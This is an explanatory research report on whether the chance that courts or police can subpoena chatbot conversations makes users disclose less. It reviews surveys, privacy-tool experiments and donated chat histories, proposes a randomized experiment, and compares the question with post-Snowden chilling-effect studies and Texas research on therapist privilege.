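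Most participants were comfortable asking chatbots about reproductive health in general, but fewer were willing to ask about abortion. Of the nine participants in states that ban abortion, six said legal risk was their main reason for not asking, while two had asked or said they would. In the other states, five would ask a chatbot about abortion and four would not, partly because they preferred other sources and partly because they feared legal consequences. One participant in Virginia, where abortion was legal, still didn't want to leave data that someone could subpoena.

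Some participants assumed much more disclosure than is known to happen. One said that people in ban states should assume their data are "going straight to the authorities". Kaleva and colleagues found no evidence that popular chatbots conduct this kind of surveillance. The fear has some basis, since companies do report some users to the police without being asked, but that is very different from passing on every question about abortion.

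Kaleva and colleagues suggest that real prosecutions based on digital health data made the danger easier to imagine. Kwesi and colleagues' participants, by contrast, struggled to imagine how anyone could use their anxieties against them. The father's chat is about drinking and shame, so he may struggle to imagine this too. But the mother's lawyer would know how to use the chat against him in their custody dispute.

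### How many people know about subpoenas?

In October 2025, just after OpenAI's general preservation duty ended, a survey commissioned by Kolmogorov Law, a California law firm, polled 1,000 adults who had used AI chatbots. Half did not know that someone could subpoena their conversations and use them as evidence, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle, although 56% had sought legal advice from a chatbot. Sixty-five percent were concerned about their chats being used in court, and 51% said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they were told about subpoenas.

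That last result suits a law firm, which also promoted the survey through syndicated articles such as KVIA's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*. In the survey, 67% of respondents said AI chats should be privileged, which the article presents as a misconception. But this is an opinion about what the law should be, and someone can hold it while knowing that chats are not privileged, as Sam Altman does. The figure for concern is also hard to interpret, because mentioning court use in a survey may prompt a worry that respondents did not have before.

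A poll taken four months after *Heppner* found even less awareness. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports on an online survey of 1,944 US adults between June 17 and 27, 2026. Only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. The survey covered six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, and 43% of respondents knew none of them, including a third of self-described active AI users. DuckDuckGo promotes its own chat service as a private alternative, so it benefits if people find these results alarming.

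The drop from 50% to 25% doesn't mean that awareness fell, because Kolmogorov Law surveyed only chatbot users, while DuckDuckGo also included non-users. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that about half of US adults use chatbots. If the same was true of DuckDuckGo's sample, awareness among the chatbot users in it could have been as high as 50%, but only if no non-users knew about subpoenas. The mix of respondents therefore probably explains only part of the gap, and differences in wording and recruitment may explain the rest.

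In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Among parents with children at home, 43% had. DuckDuckGo did not report whether people who knew about subpoenas confided less than the others, which would have tested the link between awareness and candor more directly.

Neither poll has a comparable one from before the 2025 order or before *Heppner*, so it is unclear whether either event made the public more aware that chats can be disclosed. Lawyers have noticed, and some in the US are telling clients not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants when their freedom or legal liability is at stake, according to an April Reuters report quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). This warning may come too late for many people. In another Kolmogorov Law survey of 1,000 US adults, reported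 in Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026), 42% said they would use AI before contacting a lawyer about a legal issue.

### OpenAI's argument that its terms told users

In August 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss a suit by a ChatGPT user who accuses it of wrongly disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that she had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. The suit concerns disclosure to companies, not to courts or the police, but Judge Rakoff reasoned similarly when he relied on Anthropic's privacy policy to find that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality.

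A court may hold people to terms they never read, so the surveys don't defeat OpenAI's defense, but they do show that the terms are poor evidence of what users believe. Thirteen of the 21 people that Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said they never read privacy policies. One plausible reason is the policies' length, which Cawley (2026) reports in *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*. Companies disclose in their policies that they train on consumer chats by default, yet 53% of DuckDuckGo's respondents didn't know this or weren't sure.

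In the New York Times case, OpenAI argued instead that users' openness depended on its promise to process deletions. Both arguments can be legally sound, since its policies contain both the promise and the exceptions. But they are harder to reconcile as descriptions of what users think, because people who rely on the promise when they decide what to type may not know about the exceptions.

### Why both ignorance and exaggerated fear matter

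If half or more of users don't know that their chats can be subpoenaed, that risk can't be affecting what those users type. Their openness doesn't mean that they have accepted the risk, and it may not last once they learn of it. As a hypothetical example, if half of users know and one in five of those leaves something out as a result, then one in ten users is holding back. If the other half found out and reacted the same way, the proportion would double to one in five without any change in the law.

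Users who overestimate the risk of disclosure hold back more than the risk justifies. Government requests for chats are rare, though the risk may be higher for a woman whom the police already suspect of having an illegal abortion. Fear can also keep people from getting useful answers. One of Kaleva and colleagues' participants, who lived in Tennessee, wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she didn't want to share that information. She may have feared the law or simply wanted privacy. Another participant worried that the authorities could take an old question about abortion as proof that a later miscarriage had been deliberate.

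Accurate information would therefore affect these two groups in opposite ways. People who had never heard of subpoenas could become more guarded after learning about them, while fearful people could become more open after learning how rare government requests are. The net effect would depend on the size of each group, which the surveys don't establish.

People may also worry about the wrong risk and take precautions that don't prevent legal disclosure. One of Kaleva and colleagues' participants used a separate account, a private browser window and a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to ask about period cramps. These steps make it harder for a stranger to connect the chat with her, but they would not excuse her from handing it over in a lawsuit if it was relevant. If the father worries mainly about hackers, he might leave out his and his children's names but describe his drinking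 in full. The mother's lawyer, who already knows who he is, could still ask him for the chat.

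## Do people tell a chatbot less when the record may be read?

If the father reads about *Heppner* and realizes that the mother's lawyer could ask for his chats, he may leave out the drinking, or he may type it anyway because it is two in the morning and he wants an answer. No published experiment appears to have told some chatbot users, but not others, that the police or a court could obtain their conversation, and then compared what they typed. No published study appears to compare chats from before and after the May 2025 order or *Heppner*, either.

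There are plenty of predictions that people will tell a chatbot less if the record may be read. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* argues that users' sense of psychological safety "could vanish" once they believe that someone is recording or studying their data. That is plausible, but the article offers no measurements. The closest experiments varied something other than whether the record might be read, such as whether the chatbot would remember it.

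### A chatbot that forgets

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 US adults talked to a chatbot in two short sessions about a day apart. For 64 participants, the chatbot called itself a companion, said it would remember them, and displayed the first conversation above the second. For the other 63, it called itself a "friendly stranger" and said it would remember nothing. Everyone answered questions about loneliness in one session and about hobbies in the other, in random order.

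People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the forgetful chatbot than with the companion. Their average comfort ratings were 5.98 and 5.53 out of 7, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap was clear only among people who got the loneliness questions first (5.96 against 5.20). Among people who had chatted about hobbies the day before, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

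People may feel comfortable without disclosing more. They wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but this difference could be due to chance. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 words or more, which is 30% of what the companion group wrote, so it could easily have missed a smaller but still important effect.

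The study provides even weaker evidence about truthfulness. Participants rated their own honesty at 6.58 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion, again with no clear difference. Both averages are near the top of the scale, and someone who has just been less than honest may not admit it when asked. The researchers did not read the messages, so they could not check the ratings.

The study also varied only what the chatbot said it would remember. Cox and colleagues logged both groups' messages, and nobody mentioned courts or the police. People may prefer a forgetful chatbot because it can't bring up their loneliness in a later conversation. A temporary chat offers the same relief, even though the company may still keep a copy for a while. If users' comfort depends on whether the chatbot appears to forget, the legal exposure created by the company's copy may not affect it much.

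### Editing the record, or pausing before sending

In Li, Xiao and Li's *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 US adults about their education, work and use of AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden that use. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. A second group could edit the transcript first. A third could edit it with an AI tool that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them with a placeholder or vaguer wording.

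| | No editing | Editing alone | Editing with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Participants who reduced their identifying details | – | 23% | 71% |
| Average answer quality (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

The tool had a large effect, but the chance to edit without it had none. Yet neither the quality scores nor the length of the messages differed reliably, so people can remove much of what identifies them and still give a useful answer. The father could leave out the town and his children's ages but describe his drinking in full.

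Most of this happened after people had typed their answers, whereas a chatbot company receives a message as soon as the user sends it. But the third group may also have disclosed less while typing. Editing cut its identifying details by 41%, which implies that it originally typed about 0.18 per message, fewer than the group that couldn't edit. These participants knew throughout the interview that an AI would check the transcript for privacy problems, which may have made them more careful. Chance could also explain the gap, and the experiment was not designed to test for this earlier effect.

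Three of the 24 edits that Li and colleagues classified in the second group changed an answer instead of deleting it. One participant replaced the year 2018 with 2023. This may have been a correction or a disguise, and the quality score could not be used to determine which, because it measured relevance, clarity and specificity. Three edits are far too few to estimate how often people falsify a record, but they illustrate why falsehoods are harder to study than omissions, since a transcript with a false date looks as complete as one with the true date.

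In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) intervened before users sent their messages. They asked ten computer science students, who did not know the study was about privacy, to do everyday tasks in an imitation of ChatGPT, such as summarizing emails and searching a lease. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none of the ten used the privacy settings.

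In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send details such as names or Social Security numbers. Nine students triggered it with sensitive details from the task documents. Three anonymized everything it flagged, five anonymized some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. After seeing the panel, four began removing some details by hand before sending. But the panel always came in the second session and there was no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the change. The details also belonged to invented people, whom students had little reason to protect.

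*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven participants said a similar panel had made them more cautious. One said they had since started removing or faking private data in their prompts where possible. These are self-reports, which may differ from what participants typed afterward.

### What people say they would do

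Other researchers have asked people how willing they would be to confide in an imagined chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated how much each of four privacy controls, from a set of nine, would change their willingness to use a chatbot for such conversations.

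Participants responded best to being able to delete a conversation or a whole account, and anonymous chat did about as well. Compared with deleting a conversation, the odds of a higher rating were 69% lower for a training opt-out and 75% lower for running the AI on the user's own device. Local processing would leave the company with no chat to hand over, but many participants didn't understand it. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device. The 2025 order suspended the effect of deletion, the control participants liked best.

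A few participants raised legal exposure themselves. One worried about chats facing scrutiny "in a court of law", and another feared that honesty about mental health could lead to the police coming to their home. But the study did not vary legal exposure, so it can't show how much these fears reduced willingness.

Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg came closer in design. They had 157 people evaluate scenarios about the use of AI in research. The scenarios separately varied how long the data was kept, whether it was used to train a model and who else could access it. This design can separate conditions that a real privacy policy combines, but participants were judging a hypothetical situation with none of their own secrets at stake.

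How well such answers predict behavior is debatable. Kwesi and colleagues defend their method by citing a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behavior on websites and social networks. In the interview experiment, however, the two groups that could edit reported similar confidence and control, even though one left more than twice as many identifying details in its transcripts. Imagined scenarios are therefore better evidence of which protections people value than of how much they would type.

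### What people actually type

To avoid relying on stated intentions, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 users in the US and four European countries to donate their ChatGPT histories. The users had written most of these chats before they knew researchers would read them. An AI classifier found personal data in 35% of the nearly 135,000 conversations analyzed, which dated from January 2023 to October 2025. Health was the most common topic. By mid-2025, most participants were disclosing personal data, and the kinds they disclosed had become more varied.

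This makes a collapse in disclosure among these users unlikely, at least up to the first weeks after the preservation order. A modest effect is still possible, because disclosure was already rising and that rise could have hidden a small drop caused by the order. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and they had to be willing to give researchers their history. The sample would therefore exclude anyone who had quit ChatGPT over privacy after a few chats, and the histories would ordinarily exclude chats that users had deleted.

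The rate is lower in chats that people choose to publish. Ranise and colleagues (2026) report that 8% of 100,342 publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini carried privacy risks from private or sensitive data. The audience may not explain the difference between 8% and 35%, because the two studies used different definitions and classifiers. People also usually decide to share a chat after writing it, so the lower figure may reflect which chats they pick rather than any change in what they type.

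### Why worried people still disclose

Most of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues considered chats sensitive, yet many had discussed their health or finances with the chatbot. The explanation with the best experimental support is that people paste in text and press send out of habit, without thinking about privacy. In the interview experiment, both editing groups were equally able to remove details, but most people did so only when a tool pointed the details out and made the change easy. Most of the ten students likewise did nothing until a panel interrupted them.

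Habit better explains why someone leaves a phone number in a pasted lease than why the father discloses his drinking, which he knows is sensitive. For disclosures like his, a sense of not being judged may matter more. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who valued chatbots partly because they felt free of judgment and could disclose at their own pace. The greater comfort with the forgetful chatbot fits this explanation, and some of its users said the framing made them feel less judged.

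It also matters whose judgment people fear. Kwesi and colleagues' participants often pictured someone close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse" or a relative who knew the phone's password. A chatbot can seem private to someone hiding something from their family, and it usually is, but in a custody dispute the spouse they hid it from can request the chats as the opposing party.

How much people need help also affects what they disclose. Some participants in the same study objected to extra login steps because a person in distress wants help immediately. People may also share details to get a better answer. Eight of the ten students considered whether a detail mattered to the task, and some kept details in because removing them might make the chatbot less accurate. If the father leaves out alcohol, he gets advice that doesn't fit his custody case. However, greater need doesn't always bring more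 disclosure. Purohit and Heuer's participants considered chatbots inadequate for trauma and suicidal crises, where the need for help is greatest.

The idea that people confide in chatbots because they have no alternative is harder to assess. In Kwesi and colleagues' sample, 61% had received mental health care at some point and 19% were receiving it. Many had therefore had someone else to confide in, although they may not be able to afford a former therapist or reach one when they need to talk. Researchers could test the idea better by offering some users free, confidential counseling and measuring whether they then told the chatbot less.

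About one in six of these participants no longer believed that any control could protect them. Some people who feel this way may disclose freely because they think precautions are useless, but one participant resolved to share only what they would be comfortable with everyone on the planet knowing. A survey that measures distrust but not behavior would group both kinds of people together.

### How the chatbot's manner changes disclosure

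How much users disclose depends on how a chatbot talks to them as well as on their privacy concerns. In *Power of Words*, an 84-person study by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), chatbots whose conversational style was designed to draw out particular private information got about three times as much of it as chatbots without that style. Users also rated the chatbots with that style as more empathetic and trustworthy.

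*Tell Me About Yourself* (2019) describes an earlier study in which people were less likely to share sensitive information, such as financial or health stress, with a chatbot that had a personality. It also cites a study in which people trusted a customer service chatbot more when it told them where their information was stored. A notice about records could reassure some users, especially if they had assumed something worse.

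Changes in how chatbots talk also complicate comparisons over time. In the donated histories, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the period. Users also disclosed more, though Karnam and colleagues did not show that one caused the other. If news about the courts made users warier while a friendlier model made them more open, total disclosure might not change.

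### What usage data could show

OpenAI could look for a reaction to the 2025 order by comparing weekly rates of deletion, temporary chat use and training opt-out before and after May 13, without anyone reading a conversation. But a change in any of these rates could be interpreted in more than one way.

Deletions could have risen because users were nervous, or fallen because users heard that OpenAI had to keep deleted chats. People also delete chats because they don't want to see them again. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants described old emotional chats as a "cringe archive". Of the participants asked about deleting conversations, 46% said they had used the feature for emotionally sensitive chats. Deletion data would also miss some attempts, because some of the women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed thought that typing a prompt such as "Delete" would erase their information.

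A rise in temporary chats would show that people had switched modes, but they might be as frank as before. Opt-out rates probably understate worry. Only 14% of the participants asked about the training opt-out had used it in emotional conversations. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), users complained that the controls were unclear, and one found that ChatGPT had renamed the setting while online guides still used the old name. Above all, none of these rates counts users who leave something out of an ordinary chat.

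The figures filed in the New York Times case can't settle the question either. As long as they are redacted, outsiders can't check the judge's "permissible inference" about why users delete chats. Even if the court unsealed them, they would mainly show how deleted chats differ in content from the ones users keep. To learn whether the order changed behavior, researchers would need rates from before and after it, and a comparison with users of Claude or Gemini, to whom the order did not apply.

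A similar study of *Heppner* would also have difficulty separating the ruling's effect from that of advertising. Judge Rakoff ruled in February 2026, the same month OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for many US users, according to Christakis. If those users became more guarded that spring, they may have been thinking of advertisers. Many people also don't know that courts can obtain chats, so either event could have strongly affected those who noticed it while barely changing the average across all users.

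### An experiment that would answer the question

A randomized experiment avoids these problems because other news affects every group equally. Researchers working with a chatbot company could recruit existing users for a study of how people use chatbots and show each person one of five notices at the start of every new conversation for several weeks.

| Group | Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The chatbot can make mistakes | Measures behavior with a notice unrelated to privacy |
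| Storage | The company stores this conversation and may keep a copy for a time after deletion | Isolates the effect of a record |
| Human review | Don't enter anything you wouldn't want a reviewer to see | Tests a human reader inside the company |
| Legal access | The company stores this conversation, and the police or an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it | Adds legal exposure to the storage notice |
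| Legal access with odds | The same, with the number of government requests per million users | Tests whether accurate odds reduce the effect |

The most important comparison is between the storage and legal access groups, since both learn about the record but only the legal access group learns who outside the company might obtain it. Gemini already has a notice similar to the human review one, and Christakis describes it as the only assistant he compared with such a candid warning in its consumer interface.

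The researchers should measure all four ways candor can fall. For omissions, they could use an automated classifier to count the sensitive facts in each conversation, separately from names and other identifiers. For channel switching, they could track temporary chats and days of use, and ask afterward whether people took a question elsewhere. For feedback, they could insert an answer with a known error and see whether people still rated it, and how harshly.

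To measure truthfulness, researchers need to ask about a fact they already know. They could give each participant a private score on a test of financial knowledge, for example, and later have them ask the chatbot for advice based on that score. If people in the legal access group misreported their scores more often than people in the storage group, the notice would have made them less truthful. A score invented for the study is less embarrassing than a drinking problem, so this test would probably underestimate the effect on real secrets.

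The study must also run for more than one session, long enough to show whether the effect fades. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing against users' views whenever an ordinary conversation allowed it shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, about a tenth of the effect of a single persuasive conversation in the same sample. Persuasion is a different subject, but a privacy notice could similarly have less effect when it is a small part of a conversation about something else.

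Small effects require large samples. If 35% of conversations contain personal data, as in the donated histories, detecting a fall to 30% would take about 1,400 people per group with one conversation each, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 34% would take about 35,000 per group. More conversations from each person would reduce these numbers somewhat, but only a chatbot company could easily get the larger sample.

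The methods needed to study this question already exist. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined a 28-day randomized trial of 981 people with automated classification of more than 3 million conversations, without human review of those conversations. An outside team should still publish the study plan in advance and control the analysis, because a company that argues in court about its users' candor has a stake in the result.

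Ethics would limit the design. Every notice must be true, so the researchers couldn't promise one group complete secrecy. Someone could also subpoena the study's own chat logs, so the researchers should keep the classifier's counts and erase the text as soon as possible. To avoid influencing behavior, they could withhold the study's exact purpose until the end, as Nezhad and colleagues did, and then let participants withdraw their data.

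The notice could do harm if it stopped someone in danger from asking for help. The researchers would have to screen out people in crisis, show every group information about crisis services, and let an independent board stop the trial. They should also exclude anyone involved in a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, because the study might lead them to create evidence against themselves. That would exclude the father, so the experiment could not directly measure how people with the most to lose would react.

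## What do earlier studies of surveillance and confidentiality show?

After the public learned in 2013 that the US government was collecting internet data on a huge scale, researchers checked whether people avoided certain topics online. Others have studied whether patients tell a therapist less when a court can obtain what they say. These studies give an idea of how large the effect of legal exposure on chatbot users could plausibly be, though they don't measure it.

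### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

On June 6, 2013, newspapers began to report on classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people learned of it only that month, so researchers could compare behavior before and after the news.

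Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He then fitted this model to the monthly totals:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

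Here β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change when they occurred, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterward.

The model showed an immediate drop of over 30%. Two wars in Gaza had sent many readers to the article on Hamas, and without that article, the drop was just under 25%. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so Penney compared the more sensitive terrorism articles, which he selected using ratings from 415 online workers, with articles that readers had less reason to avoid.

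| Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall in views | Could chance explain the fall? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | No |
| 23 on domestic security, such as the coast guard | 19% | Not at first, but yes after a correction that shrinks the fall to 7% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No |

The size of the chilling effect depends on which comparison best shows what would have happened without the disclosures. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 11 percentage points more than views of Wikipedia as a whole, 7 more than those of the domestic security articles and 24 more than those of the infrastructure articles. Penney calls the 19% fall for the domestic security articles statistically insignificant, but his appendix lists a p-value of 0.01. The fall becomes insignificant only after he corrects for the tendency of neighboring months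 to resemble each other. With that correction, the estimated fall for the terrorism articles is 25%, which is 18 points more than for the domestic security articles.

Penney also found signs of a lasting effect. With the Hamas article excluded, views of the terrorism articles rose by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, then fell by about 26,000 a month until the data end in August 2014. But if the Hamas article is included, chance could explain the change in trend. Penney had a good reason to exclude it, since it drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, seven weeks before the disclosures, may also have affected the results by drawing readers to terrorism articles that spring. Part of the fall in June could then be a return to normal rather than a chilling effect.

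Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group and could not tell where the readers lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere. In his data, someone who switched to reading about car bombs on a news site would look the same as someone who had stopped reading about them.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. They took the terms from the Department of Homeland Security's keywords, embarrassing topics that volunteers suggested, and Google's 50 top searches of the year, which served as a rough control group. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

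After the disclosures, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%, though Penney gives the paper's result as 5%. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and that decline came from countries other than the United States. In a letter in Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker explained that she had seen many reasons to expect no effect, including that the disclosures might not interest many people.

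*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim from this research that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It described the change as small but definite, and limited to the United States. The 2015 version of the paper reports a fall across the eleven countries, so it is clearer that such searches fell than where they fell.

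Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends, a public tool that reports searches for a term relative to all searches. A term's score can therefore fall because people search more for other things, even if just as many people search for that term. The main analysis covers only 2013, so it includes less than seven months after the disclosures.

Marthews and Tucker doubted that people had just switched to more private search engines. DuckDuckGo grew after the disclosures, but by the end of 2013 it had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google. A large shift is therefore unlikely, but sensitive searches may be a small share of all searches, so a small competitor could still have received some of those that Google lost.

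More people reported changing their behavior than these traffic figures might suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 25% of US adults who knew about the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 17% said the same about search engines. People could change their search settings and still look up the same things, so these answers don't necessarily conflict with a 5% or 10% fall in sensitive searches. Marthews and Tucker also cite a survey by the writers' organization PEN, in which 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond.

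### Does therapy depend on privilege?

Telling a chatbot about a drinking problem is more like talking to a therapist than like looking up information about bombs. American law assumes that legal exposure damages therapy. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, killed a man while on duty and then had counseling sessions with a social worker. The administrator of the man's estate sued her and sought the social worker's notes.

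In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist-patient privilege protects confidential communications between therapists and their patients. Its central claim, quoted in *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, was that effective therapy "depends upon an atmosphere of confidence and trust" in which the patient speaks frankly. The Court also reasoned that refusing the privilege would gain litigants little, because patients who feared disclosure would never say what litigants wanted to use. The online casebook H2O's *Excerpt from Jaffee v. Redmond* recommends Justice Scalia's dissent for drawing attention to the questionable assumptions behind this privilege and others.

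A law professor and a psychiatrist had tested those assumptions 14 years earlier in Texas, which had no general privilege for therapy until 1979. *The Privilege Study* (Shuman and Weiner, 1982) surveyed 121 adult education students, 79 patients, 84 psychiatrists and 48 judges. The students were asked whether they would tell a therapist about topics such as sexual fantasies, theft and cheating on taxes. On average, about 76% said they would, whether or not the question mentioned a privilege. When the students learned that no privilege existed and a court could force the therapist to testify, the figure fell to 53%. The most affected topics included theft, violence and tax evasion, which had legal consequences. Willingness to discuss sex fell only slightly.

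The true drop may be smaller than 23 percentage points. In the last question, Shuman and Weiner asked whether the lack of a privilege would "affect" the discussion of each subject. A student could answer yes and still raise the subject, but more carefully.

Shuman and Weiner also found that most people didn't know the law. Only 26% of the students and 27% of the patients knew, or guessed correctly, that Texas had a privilege. Weiner and Shuman's *The privilege study* (1983) reports that just 45% of the psychiatrists did. Shuman and Weiner therefore criticized a 1962 *Yale Law Journal* survey in which 71% of lay people said they would be less open with a therapist who had a legal duty to disclose confidences in court. They argued that the question itself alerted people to a danger they might never have considered.

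The patients cared about confidentiality, but few connected it with the law. When they first thought about therapy, 54% had considered confidentiality, yet only 8% said that knowing of a privilege would have led them to seek treatment earlier. To keep their conversations private, 96% relied strongly on the therapist's ethics, while 12% relied on a law. About 40% had withheld something from their therapist, but 70% of the items withheld concerned sex and only 4% concerned possible crimes. Shuman and Weiner concluded that patients mainly feared their therapist's judgment.

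Insurance claims showed no sign that the new privilege had brought in people who had previously avoided psychiatric care. Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Texas recorded 9,682 initial psychiatric interviews in 1980, the first full year after the law passed. That was more than in 1978 but fewer than in 1976 or 1977.

These results weaken the claim that therapy needs a privilege to work. Shuman and Weiner also note that therapists in Britain and most of Canada practiced without one. But the patients had been in therapy for a median of three years, so the sample left out anyone whom fear of disclosure had kept away. The law also couldn't have reassured many people, because few knew about it. The Texas data suggest that passing the statute changed little, but not that patients would have spoken as freely if they had expected a court to read their words.

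The judges reported that the admissibility of patients' confidences came up consistently only in domestic relations cases, and one of them estimated that it came up 50 times a year. These cases include custody disputes, so the judges' answers are especially relevant to the father.

### When therapists must warn others

Patients seem to react more when their therapist tells them confidentiality has limits. In 1976 California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. Critics predicted patients would stop trusting their therapists. A year later the *Stanford Law Review* surveyed 1,272 psychologists and psychiatrists in the state, and Shuman and Weiner summarize the results.

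Nearly a quarter of the therapists had seen patients become reluctant to discuss violent tendencies after hearing that the therapist might break confidentiality. A quarter had lost patients who feared this. Their median loss was three patients, just over 1% of the average 240 that a therapist treated in a year. That is much smaller than the collapse critics had predicted, though the patients who left may have been among the most dangerous. Only 11% of therapists always discussed confidentiality, so many patients may not have known its limits.

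The survey relied on what therapists noticed. They would have missed a patient who stayed in treatment and quietly stopped mentioning violence.

### Promises of confidentiality

Survey researchers can test the effect of a confidentiality promise more directly by giving people different assurances and asking them all the same questions. In a 1978 experiment by Eleanor Singer, described by Shuman and Weiner, one third of respondents received a promise of absolute confidentiality, one third received a qualified promise, and the rest heard nothing about confidentiality. The promise made no significant difference to how many people took part, but it had a small effect on responses to some sensitive questions.

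One of these questions was whether the respondent had ever smoked marijuana more than three times a week. Among those given an absolute promise, 3.1% refused to answer, compared with 7.5% of those given no promise and 10.6% of those given a qualified one. The higher refusal rate with a qualified promise than with none could be chance, since this is one question out of many, but the exceptions may also have reminded people of a risk they would otherwise have ignored.

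A 1995 review by Singer and colleagues of experiments on confidentiality assurances found that assurances can improve answers to sensitive questions, but that elaborate ones can raise suspicion. Chatbot companies' promises to delete conversations have exceptions. If chatbot users react as respondents in those experiments did, a prominent reminder of the exceptions could make them more guarded than they would be if the exceptions appeared only in a policy they never read.

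Refusal rates also miss people who answer but lie. Someone who smoked marijuana every day could answer "no" and count as a cooperative respondent. The figures for Wikipedia and Google don't measure how often people lie because they fear disclosure either.

### How well the comparison fits chatbots

Pew's figures imply that about 88% of US adults knew of the NSA's surveillance programs, while only 25% of respondents in DuckDuckGo's survey knew about subpoenas for chats. This suggests a smaller average effect for chatbots, at least for now. However, the threat to chatbot users is more concrete. Penney had no evidence that the government had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia and attributed the decline to a broader unease about surveillance, whereas courts have already used chats against people such as Schaefer, the student who damaged 17 cars. One widely reported case could have a stronger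 effect on people who recognize their own situation in it.

Chats are also more sensitive than most page views because people admit things about themselves in them. The Texas students said they would hold back most on subjects with legal consequences, so the effect should be larger for admissions like the father's. It should be close to zero for recipes and computer code, which people wouldn't mind a judge reading. Averaging over all conversations would therefore understate the effect on sensitive ones.

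Chatbot users have another reason for caution because a log preserves the whole exchange, possibly alongside years of others, whereas a therapist's notes are a selective summary. But a cautious chatbot user may get worse advice, while a cautious Wikipedia reader misses only one article. The chatbot experiments also suggested that many users may not think about the record at all.

The lack of a human listener could either weaken or strengthen the effect of legal exposure on candor. Patients in Texas mostly feared their therapist's judgment, so users who feel that a chatbot doesn't judge them may stay candid despite a remote legal risk. But users who have been more candid with a chatbot than with a therapist also have more to withhold if they become afraid. The patients could rely on their therapist's professional ethics, while a user who stops trusting the company's promises has no similar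 reassurance.

The effect also depends on what alternatives people have. Someone who wanted to read about terrorism in 2013 could easily use another website, so some of the readers who stopped using Wikipedia for this may have lost little. Chatbot users can also switch to a temporary chat or another service, which would make the effect on one company's logs larger than the effect on candor overall. For intimate or urgent problems, the realistic alternative may be a lawyer or therapist the user can't afford. Those users are likely to keep talking to the chatbot, so the effect on them should be smaller.

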